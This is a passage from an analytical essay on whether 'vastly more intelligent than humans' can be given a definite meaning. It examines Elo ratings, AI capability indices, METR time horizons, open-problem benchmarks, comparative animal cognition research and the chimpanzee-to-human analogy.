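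Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2,882 in 2014, the highest ever reached by a human, and has been closer to 2,840 in recent years. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, is rated a little above 3,600 on lists maintained by computer-chess enthusiasts. If the two ratings are comparable, the gap of close to 800 points means that Stockfish would score about 99 points in a hundred games against Carlsen, and that it is about as far ahead of him as he is ahead of a good club player. That comparison could give "vastly" a definite meaning in chess. The ratings may not be comparable, however, because Carlsen's comes from games against people and Stockfish's from games against other programs. With few games linking the two groups, nobody can be sure that the two lists start from the same point.

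Elo ratings have no true zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would change no prediction, so it is meaningless to say that Stockfish's rating is more than 25% higher than Carlsen's.

They may also have a ceiling. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), two perfect players always draw. Hutter uses this game as an example of a world in which there is clearly a most intelligent way to behave. Chess also has an optimal strategy, searching every line of play to the end of the game, but the search is far too long for any real computer. A perfect player might therefore have a higher rating than Stockfish, but no player could earn a higher rating than the perfect player by playing better chess.

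The ratings' most serious limitation is that they apply only to chess. Bostrom dismisses Elo ratings for this purpose because losing at chess is not what worries people about superintelligence. One could set up similar contests in debating or trading, but each would produce its own rating, and combining the ratings would again require choosing weights.

### Which facts could favour one scale

Someone could accept the results of every game and still record them on a different scale. Hutter imagines that the optimal chess program has an intelligence of 1, and that at each time *t* before 1 the best program available has an intelligence of *t*. The best program's intelligence reaches 1 in a finite time, without an explosion. He then measures the same programs by 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original number. This keeps the programs in the same order, but intelligence now goes to infinity as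 *t* approaches 1.

Hutter doesn't say how to measure *I*, but it is easier to picture if it stands for the share of points that a player takes from one fixed opponent. Then the Elo formula gives a third scale:

| Share of points, *I* | 1/(1 − *I*) | Elo lead over the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 382 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 798 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

From each row to the next, the gains shrink in the first column, grow in the second and stay about the same in the third, so whether progress is slowing, speeding up or steady depends on the column.

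Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. He argues that a program at *t* + 0.001 is only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at *t*, and that a program at 1 is a thousand times more intelligent than one at 0.001, not infinitely more. This is reasonable as an intuition, but it assumes that equal steps of *I* are equal steps of intelligence, which someone who preferred another scale would deny. On the other side, he suggests that in a society of nearly optimal agents, a tiny advantage might decide which one survives, as a split second decides a race.

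Temperature shows how facts can settle a dispute of this kind. Early thermometers that used different liquids could agree at two fixed points and disagree between them, so equal steps on one were unequal on another. In the nineteenth century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based a scale on how much work an ideal engine can get from heat passing between two temperatures. That amount is the same whatever substance the engine uses, which is a good reason to prefer this scale to one that depends on how mercury expands. Chess ratings have weaker support of the same sort, because a given gap predicts roughly the same result at every level. For intelligence in general, the equivalent would be a law that connects equal gaps with equal effects in every kind of mind, and nobody has found one.

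Without a law, people could choose a scale connected to something they care about, such as how much computing a given improvement requires or how many more problems the improved mind can solve. These scales can rate the same improvement differently, since one that requires little computing might still decide a war. "Vastly" would then be relative to the chosen scale. However, a lead that is large in computing required, speed and results would be vast on any of these scales, while a lead that looks large only after someone applies 1/(1 − *I*) would not be.

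### Indices built from many benchmarks

The closest thing to an Elo rating for AI systems is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It belongs to a family of methods, *item response theory*, that psychologists developed for examinations. Each model has an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is a number that describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Apart from *a*, this is the Elo formula with a benchmark as the opponent. A statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. Two models can then have comparable numbers even if they took different tests, provided that other models connect the tests.

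The zero and the unit are free choices, as they are for Celsius. Epoch AI originally fixed them by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 is therefore 24 points ahead of GPT-5, which was 20 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparing those gaps is meaningful if the formula fits. But although 174 is 16 per cent more than 150, it is not meaningful to call Fable 5.2 16 per cent more capable than GPT-5, because the zero is arbitrary.

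The index therefore measures the distance between models on a particular mixture of tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, the order reverses, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and Astra at 164. On mathematics benchmarks alone, Astra scores 170. A two-point lead on the overall index is weak evidence of which model is better at a given kind of work, but Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 would be harder to reverse by changing the mixture.

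Some recent claims about the pace of AI progress depend on the steps of such an index being equal. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal research in 2026 using Anthropic's version of the index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On that basis, the company made about two years of progress in one year.

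Suppose, to simplify, that scores rose by 10 points in one year and by 19 in the next. Someone could squeeze the upper part of the scale so that those 19 points count as 10. Every model would keep its rank, but the acceleration would disappear. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about scores on a given scale, so it doesn't cover this possibility. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives the Epoch index better-justified estimates of uncertainty, but those estimates also take the scale as given. The formula does provide a reason not to squeeze the scale. If a gap of 10 points predicts benchmark scores equally well at the top and at the bottom, squeezing the top makes the predictions less accurate or the formula more complicated.

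The index can't measure the ability of a model that scores 100 per cent on every benchmark. Raising the model's estimated ability always improves the formula's fit, so there is no best estimate, and a slightly better model and a vastly better one would get the same scores. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as long as someone can write them. Adding people to the scale is also a problem, because the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found that a single number doesn't fit humans and models together. Distances between models on the index therefore don't yet give a distance between a model and a human.

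### Task length in human working time

METR's best-known measure uses hours, which have a true zero. A model with a *50% time horizon* of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the best models' horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot.

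Time horizons measure human time on a ratio scale, but AI ability on a less regular one. Two hours is twice one hour, but a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have twice the ability of a model with a one-hour horizon, and each doubling isn't necessarily an equal step in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) tested whether the steps are equal, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that every tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty. Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both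 are tenfold increases.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 10 hours might really be as short as about 4 hours or as long as 23. Including people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount leaves the number of doublings between them unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. That error might matter more, because it would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling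 time.

METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update adds tasks that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's account of the update, describes capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. More tasks can extend the scale only so far. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, a little over twelve doublings from 16 hours. At one doubling every four months, horizons would reach it in about four years, and no individual could do a longer task. METR could count a team's hours instead, but the answer would depend on how well the team worked together.

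The blogger Ramez Naam argues that METR's hours are already misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than predicted. He attributes this to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. If he is right, METR's hours have the same weakness as Elo points, because they measure performance at one kind of task and are a weaker guide to performance at others.

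A long horizon also could not establish that a mind is vastly superior to ours, because every task on the scale is one that people can finish, or that METR believes they could. A machine with a horizon of ten thousand hours could do what a person does in five years of work, but its horizon would not be evidence that it could do anything a patient person couldn't.

### Problems that nobody has solved

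To detect abilities that no human has, a test needs questions that no human has answered. Such a test is possible because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1, a number with 21 digits, is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Cole is said to have spent three years of Sundays finding these factors, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in a few minutes.

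Epoch AI's FrontierMath tests use this asymmetry. Since September 2026 they have included 68 problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Graders don't need to know the answers in advance, because they can recognise a correct one by testing an example, as with Cole's factors, or by checking a proof.

Software can check proofs that are too long for people to check. Lean, for example, is a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. In November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and that Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need about twenty months to read the longer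 version and less than three days to read the shorter one. If the report is right, Lean could certify the first proof before anyone had read it through. People would still have to check that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, since a proof of a slightly different statement would be worth much less.

Solving an open problem shows that a machine did something no human had done, but not how far it exceeds human ability. Some open problems have resisted generations of experts, while others have had few serious attempts, and it can be hard to tell which is which until someone finds a solution. Solving 34 of the 68 Erdős problems instead of 17 doesn't show that a machine is twice as capable, because the additional 17 might be much harder than the first 17 or only slightly harder. An item response model could estimate the problems' difficulties from the results of many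 AI systems. But people start with a score of zero on every problem, so this data alone could place human ability below some level without showing how far below.

Choosing problems because they are unsolved also favours the machine. Suppose two equally good students each have an even chance of answering any question on a long exam correctly. A teacher gives the second student 68 questions that the first got wrong, and the second gets about 34 right. The second student looks far better, but the teacher could have produced the opposite result by starting with the second student's mistakes. A fair comparison of humans with machines would also need to include problems that people solved after machines had failed at them.

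The method works only where checking is reliable, as it often is in mathematics and programming. Choosing a promising research direction is harder to check, because the choice may take years to prove right or wrong. METR's November update includes work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

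These results are evidence of a weakness in current models, but the same procedure would be a poor test of a much better model. The staff can reject a bad design because they can see what is wrong with it, but they might also reject a design that was good for reasons they couldn't follow. Using the evaluation for a few years might reveal its value, but by then people would be comparing it with what they had learned in the meantime.

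## Whether animals can be ranked by intelligence

Chalmers defines AI++ by the distance between a mouse and the most intelligent human, and many other writers use the chimpanzee similarly. These comparisons assume that animals can be ranked by intelligence, with mice fairly low, chimpanzees higher and humans at the top. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have disputed that ranking for decades.

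### The ladder of nature

Aristotle ranked living things, and later writers developed his ranking into the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, which rises from plants through simple animals to humans. Versions of the ladder survived in psychology long after Darwin. For example, in 1965 M. E. Bitterman compared how several kinds of animal learn, and described some of their behaviour as "fishlike" and some as "ratlike". Turtles behaved like rats on spatial problems and like fish on visual ones. He concluded that as one goes up the scale, new ways of learning appear in spatial problems before visual ones.

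William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected in 1969 that animals do not form a single scale. Evolution is a branching tree, and all living species are at the tips of its branches. Cats did not descend from rats, or humans from chimpanzees. Each species has evolved separately for millions of years, so there is no reason to expect their abilities to form a smooth progression. Dewey (2007) explains in a psychology textbook that putting rat, cat, monkey and human in a line wrongly suggests that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat.

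Some species could still be more intelligent than others. Elephants, cows and mice can be ranked by weight, although none of them descended from another. Replying to Hodos and Campbell, Greenberg defends a modified ladder based on T. C. Schneirla's idea of "integrative levels", which differ in complexity. Distantly related lineages could presumably reach the same level separately, as birds and bats did in evolving flight. A psychologist would still have to test the animals to find out which level each had reached.

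### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed such tests and concluded that, leaving humans aside, there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" in intelligence (quoted in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, 2021). On this view a goldfish is as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Macphail thought humans were superior because of language.

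Macphail's argument depends on *contextual variables*, features of a test that affect the result without being part of intelligence. Suppose rats learn to go to a lit door for food in 20 trials and goldfish need 60. The fish may be less intelligent, but they may also see the light poorly, feel less hungry or find it awkward to turn in the tank. In *Vertebrate Intelligence*, Macphail considered two other reasons why nobody had demonstrated a difference in intelligence between species. Psychologists may have exaggerated the role of contextual variables, or each species' way of learning may fit its habitat so closely that comparison is improper. He found neither convincing and preferred the hypothesis that the differences do not exist.

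In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, Thomas calls Macphail's standard of proof unfair. Macphail would accept a difference in intelligence between species only after experimenters consistently reported that some species fail a task. But failures are hard to publish because poor eyesight or lack of interest might explain them. A lack of proven differences is also weak evidence of equality, because the tests may be too crude to detect a difference.

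Two reviews disagree about how much of the hypothesis survives. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) argues from recent experiments on birds that intelligence varies between species. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) finds no differences in kind among non-human vertebrates but accepts differences of degree. It suggests that species differ mainly in how much an experimenter has to allow for contextual variables. A species that can solve a problem in almost any apparatus would then be more intelligent than one that needs an apparatus designed to suit it. However, humans design the apparatus, and they may find it easier to design one that suits an ape than one that suits a fish.

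### Children and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world and six were about other individuals. If large brains make humans better at thinking in general, the children should have led by about the same margin on both kinds of task. The researchers instead expected the children to lead on the social tasks, because they thought humans have evolved special skills for learning from each other. They chose children too young for school so that reading and written arithmetic would not affect the results.

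The table gives the percentage of correct responses in each domain and on some of the tasks:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tracking a reward that changes location | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
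| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understanding cues to a hidden reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. The size of that lead depends on how the social tasks are weighted. The social score averages three groups of tasks, and one group consists only of watching and copying a solution, tested in three trials. Without that group, the children's lead falls from 38 points to 20. On individual tasks, the children did significantly better than the chimpanzees on nine and significantly worse on three, so neither species did at least as well as the other on every task.

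The results are evidence against the idea that humans are better than apes by the same amount at everything. They don't prove that the human advantage is specifically social, because the children also did better on three physical tasks that required understanding causes. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctive human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

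A child might do better because the experimenters were human. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant difference between apes dealing with a human and apes dealing with another ape. The apes were also less shy of new people and objects than the children. Still, bolder apes did better on the physical tasks, so those scores partly reflect temperament.

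Adult humans would beat chimpanzees at far more of these tasks, but adults have had years of help from their culture. Herrmann and colleagues think a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. MacLean (2016) similarly distinguishes the question of how humans became so cultural from the effect of accumulated culture on what our species can do collectively. "More intelligent than a chimpanzee" could therefore describe a human brain, or a human brain together with thousands of years of other people's discoveries.

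Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and four species of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that they did about as well as apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*). *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also did about as well as apes. The scores alone can't show whether these monkeys and ravens are about as intelligent as apes or whether the battery misses whatever makes apes more intelligent.

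### Self-control and brain size

In 2014 MacLean and colleagues published a much wider comparison, which tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the *cylinder task*, an animal learns to take food out of an opaque tube through the open ends. The experimenter then switches to a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to an end again instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. In the *A-not-B task*, the animal repeatedly finds food in container A, watches the experimenter move it to container B, and has to search in B. Great apes scored highest, and absolute brain size was the best predictor of a species' performance.

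Only seven of the 36 species were birds. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to three more. The five ravens succeeded on every trial, as chimpanzees had, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times as large as a raven's. Jackdaws averaged 97 per cent, and gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large, averaged 94. Each bird had ten trials, so the gap between jackdaws and gorillas is about a quarter of a trial. Because ravens and chimpanzees both scored perfectly, we can't tell whether one has more self-control than the other, and a harder task might separate them. But the results do show that a small brain is enough for this task. Among the ten bird species with data, those with larger brains did tend to score better. Brain size may therefore help to rank species within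 a group, such as birds, without helping to rank one group against another, such as birds against apes.

Results on the A-not-B task were different. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, a later analysis of the 2014 data, reports that monkeys and apes were the only group to do better than chance. The birds did not, though only four of the seven bird species took the test. Kabadayi and colleagues distrust the task because each animal had a single trial, and because searching a third container, where no animal had ever found food, apparently counted as a lapse of self-control. They also cite an experiment in which New Caledonian crows did significantly better at the task after being trained to follow human hands.

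The two tasks may not measure self-control in the usual sense of giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. For this reason, Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, doubts that the study gives insight into how self-control evolved. Kabadayi and colleagues agree that the tasks require an animal only to hold back a movement. Cylinder scores therefore rank animals on a narrower skill than MacLean and colleagues' term "self-control" suggests.

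### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

One chimpanzee is famous for apparently beating humans at a memory test. Inoue and Matsuzawa (*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, 2007) taught three young chimpanzees and their mothers to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest test, five numerals appeared for a fraction of a second before white squares replaced them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had replaced. Guessing would succeed about once in 120 trials.

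Inoue and Matsuzawa compared nine university students with Ayumu, the best of the young chimpanzees, and his mother Ai. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students did not differ significantly. At 210 milliseconds, too short a time to move the eyes around the screen, Ayumu still got about 79 per cent right, while the students did much worse. Ai did worse than the average student throughout.

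Ayumu completed ten sessions of 50 trials, and each student completed one session. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising, so the test no longer provides evidence that his memory is superior.

Equal practice is hard to define. Ayumu had more practice with the test, but the students had used numerals since early childhood, and Ayumu began learning them at four. An experimenter could give Ayumu and the students the same number of trials, or let them all practise until they stopped improving. The second method is better for finding the best each can do, but it doesn't show who learns faster, and learning speed is also part of intelligence.

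### The general factor in animals

If all species had a single ability in different amounts, batteries of tests might reveal it. Researchers have found general factors within several species. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that the first factor accounts for 38 to 43 per cent of the variance in mice on five learning tasks, which is close to the human figure. Most bird species tested give similar results, but the results for song sparrows required two factors.

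Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, judge the evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but add that researchers still need to validate the factor before interpreting it as general intelligence. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait of any animal. Similar factors might also have different causes. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that animals' scores depend more on learned associations, while humans are more likely to work out rules.

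Even if the critics are wrong, a factor found within one species, such as mice, only ranks members of that species against each other. Ranking different species would require abilities to rise and fall together from one species to the next. Human abilities correlate strongly with one another, yet in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment the children led the chimpanzees by 76 points at copying a solution and trailed them by 51 at using a stick.

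There is some evidence that primate genera that do well on one cognitive task tend to do well on others. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of tamarin monkeys, cites a meta-analysis that found a general factor across several genera, but cautions that the correlations could be spurious. For example, if laboratories gave apes more experience of testing than lemurs, apes might do better on every task, and the factor would partly measure experience. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, also raise concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability.

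### Degree or kind

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin wrote that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind". Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in their 2008 paper *Darwin's Mistake*, arguing that only humans can reason about relations between relations. For example, a person can see that two identical cups are like two identical shoes because each pair matches, or that a conductor is to an orchestra as a general is to an army. Some trained animals can pick out matching pairs, but Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli think the animals may be responding to how varied the display looks.

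Two experiments published in *Science* make the gap look smaller. In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues gave chimpanzees a clue that food was in one place, then a clue that it was in another. The chimpanzees kept to their first choice when the new clue was weaker and tended to switch when it was stronger. After further experiments, the researchers concluded that the chimpanzees were weighing the evidence itself, and had not just learned to trust some kinds of clue more than others.

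In 2026 Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye reported a pretend tea party with Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, pretended to empty one of them and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He chose the right cup more often than chance. Given a choice between real and pretend juice, he usually took the real juice, so he had probably not mistaken one for the other. Kanzi's upbringing was very unusual, so his success is better evidence of what a bonobo can learn than of what bonobos normally do. Neither experiment tested the kind of analogy that Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli consider uniquely human.

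Darwin and his critics could both be partly right, because a small difference of degree in memory could produce a difference in kind in reasoning. Suppose that comparing two pairs requires an animal to keep four things in mind at once. An animal that can keep only three in mind has slightly less memory than one that can keep four, but it can't make the comparison at all. The two animals would be easy to rank on that kind of reasoning, but the ranking wouldn't show how far apart their minds are overall.

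### Which rankings survive fair testing

Animals can fail an intelligence test because of their senses, bodies, motivation or training. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki in their home, and after years of coaching she could say about four words. Chimpanzees have poor control over their voices, so this was a bad test of whether she could learn words. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner tried sign language with another chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned more than a hundred signs. This fairer test showed a much smaller gap between chimpanzees and humans, but a five-year-old child still knows thousands of words and constantly combines them into new sentences.

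The cylinder task has a similar problem. Kabadayi and colleagues found that four of the seven bird species in the 2014 study improved over their ten trials, perhaps because they were learning about transparent surfaces. The ravens, crows and jackdaws had been familiar with such surfaces since they were young. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* considers whether the cylinder task measures their self-regulation badly.

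Bitterman suggested a remedy for such problems. Nobody knows how to compare a fish's hunger with a rat's, so it may be impossible to make them equally hungry, but an experimenter can test both species at many levels of hunger. If the rats do better at every level, hunger doesn't explain the difference. Experimenters can vary practice, rewards and apparatus in the same way. They can't vary everything, so a failure never proves that a species lacks an ability, but the evidence that it does grows stronger each time a reasonable change in the test makes no difference. A success is easier to interpret, once the experimenter has ruled out simpler ways of solving the task.

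By this standard, few rankings of non-human animals are secure. Ayumu's lead over humans disappeared once the humans had practised. Apes have no clear lead over macaques and baboons on the main battery, or over ravens on the cylinder task. Some differences are probably real, and it would be very surprising if a goldfish were as intelligent as a chimpanzee. But much of the evidence for ranking non-human animals consists of failures on tests that suited some species better than others.

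The ranking of adult humans above other animals is much more secure. For over a century, people have tried to teach animals using speech, signs, symbols, touch screens and upbringing in human homes, but no animal has learned to write a letter or do algebra. Other species are better at some tasks, as squirrels are at remembering where they buried acorns, so humans may not strictly dominate them. But a weighting of abilities could put a squirrel above a human only by giving almost no weight to language, planning and learning from others. The advantage belongs to humans who grow up among other humans, and it may be much smaller for a human brain without a culture. Chalmers's comparison between a mouse and the most intelligent human needs only this ranking, so it would hold even if the order of ravens and chimpanzees were never settled.

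## The argument from chimpanzees to humans to higher minds

The ranking of humans above chimpanzees seems to offer a way of explaining "vastly more intelligent than humans" without units, weights or a list of domains. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans are vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees.
2. Some mind could stand in the same relation to humans, with humans in the lower place.
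3. Therefore "vastly more intelligent than humans" has a definite meaning. It applies to whatever stands to us as we stand to chimpanzees.

The argument defines a higher mind only by its relation to us, so nobody has to imagine what such a mind would think or do. Relational definitions can be precise. If Anna is 90 and Ben is 10, then "someone as much older than Anna as Anna is than Ben" means someone aged 170, even though nobody has ever been that old.

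The example works because age is a single quantity with a unit. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil likewise seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension and that all intelligent agents fall into a single order, though neither discusses intelligence at length. Without that assumption, "as we stand to chimpanzees" is only as clear as our account of how our intelligence compares with theirs. The choice of animal matters too. Chalmers uses a mouse, and popular versions use goldfish or ants, all of which presumably set a higher standard than a chimpanzee does.

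### Brains and culture

An educated adult has a different brain from a chimpanzee's and has also had years of help from other people, living and dead. We can separate these two advantages by imagining a healthy human child raised to adulthood by chimpanzees, with no language, no human tools and no people to copy. How much more intelligent than the chimpanzees would she be?

A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online forum discussion of the analogy, claims that a child without human culture behaves no more intelligently than a chimpanzee, but gives no source. Nobody could ethically run an experiment to test this. The few reported cases of such children are poor evidence, because many of the children had suffered terrible neglect and some may have had disabilities from birth.

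Events in Nicaragua are better evidence that the brain itself makes a large difference. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans grew up with no sign language and little contact with each other. When new schools brought deaf children together, the children created a sign language within a few years, and younger pupils made its grammar richer. The children had some culture, including human families and home-made gestures, but they created a language without being taught one, and no group of chimpanzees has ever done anything similar.

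On the other hand, a human brain can achieve very little without the right knowledge. The forum discussion includes a summary of Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in Australia while eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely because of how they prepared it. The explorers were probably no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they apparently didn't know how to prepare the fern. Henrich also describes isolated groups that became too small to pass on all their skills and forgot how to make complex things such as boats.

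Another participant quotes the writer David Chapman as saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That is probably too strong, since hunter-gatherers had reached every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed, while wild chimpanzees have never lived outside Africa. But people 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as ours, so the enormous difference between their abilities and ours must be almost entirely cultural.

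It is tempting to ask what percentage of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from the brain. The question may have no answer. Suppose someone could score minds on solving problems, with these invented results:

| | Without human culture | With human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 10 | 12 |
| Human | 15 | 1,000 |

The gap between a wild chimpanzee and an educated human is 990 points. If we give the chimpanzee a human brain and then human culture, the brain adds 5 points and the culture adds 985. If we give it the culture first, the culture adds 2 points and the brain adds 988. So the brain accounts for either less than 1 per cent of the gap or nearly all of it, depending on the order. Viki and Washoe, chimpanzees raised among people, benefited from their upbringing, but far less than a child does, which suggests that the real figures follow a similar pattern.

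"As we stand to chimpanzees" therefore has at least two readings. A higher mind might surpass an uneducated human by as much as an uneducated human surpasses a wild chimpanzee, a gap of only 5 points in the table. Or it might surpass an educated human by as much as an educated human surpasses a wild chimpanzee. People who find the comparison impressive are usually thinking of science and moon landings, so they must mean an educated human, or perhaps humanity as a whole.

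Artificial systems make the comparison even harder because they also learn from human culture. Another participant in the discussion doubts that a language model could have done very much in 1950, even with today's computers and programs, because there was no internet for it to learn from. A machine might surpass an individual scientist mainly because it had absorbed the work of all the others. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by using a large group of human experts as their standard.

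Power is an unreliable measure of intelligence, but humans' great power over chimpanzees may also be part of why the gap seems vast. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards, as noted in the forum discussion, yet leopards sometimes kill them and chimpanzees don't control the forest. Humans and chimpanzees are the only clear case in which a lead in intelligence has brought such complete control, and much of that control came from weapons, farming and other inventions that took many generations to develop.

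### Can the step happen again?

Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), argues that nothing could be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, because the most important differences between the two are abilities that chimpanzees lack entirely and that a species can acquire only once. These include using a symbolic language that can express complex ideas and improving on the inventions of earlier generations.

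Vinding gives the example of physics, where we can already predict the movements of the planets very accurately. A more intelligent mind could improve those predictions slightly, but by much less than we gained in going from no physics to the physics we have. He makes the same point about biology, where people have already discovered evolution by natural selection, and about technology. Humans once got energy only by eating and now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. We might harvest far more, but he regards that as only a difference in quantity.

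If Vinding is right, the second premise is false, but the phrase could still have a meaning, as "the largest prime number" does.

However, every first step can happen only once, and taking one does not rule out others. Someone who has learned to read may still learn to play the violin. Vinding needs the stronger claim that no other first steps of similar importance remain, and a chimpanzee could have made that claim before humans existed. It might have noted that chimpanzees, unlike ants, comfort their friends after a fight and strip the leaves from twigs to fish for termites. It might then have concluded that the great steps had already happened and that later animals could only improve on these abilities. It would have been wrong, because humans later developed abilities it could not imagine, such as algebra.

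Vinding would probably answer that no chimpanzee can make this argument, whereas we can. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly, so we can understand a good deal about many possible minds, including some more capable than ours. He also quotes Naam, who considers a *Matrioshka brain*, a hypothetical computer built around a star. We can use physics to work out how much computing it could do, and evolutionary theory suggests that different parts of it would compete for resources.

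This is a real difference between us and chimpanzees, but we can know a lot about a mind without following its thoughts. A physiologist can work out how much energy a chess champion's brain uses without knowing why the champion just gave up her queen. To rule out another step as great as the one from chimpanzees to humans, Vinding would also need to claim that abstract thought puts every idea within human reach, at least with enough time and paper.

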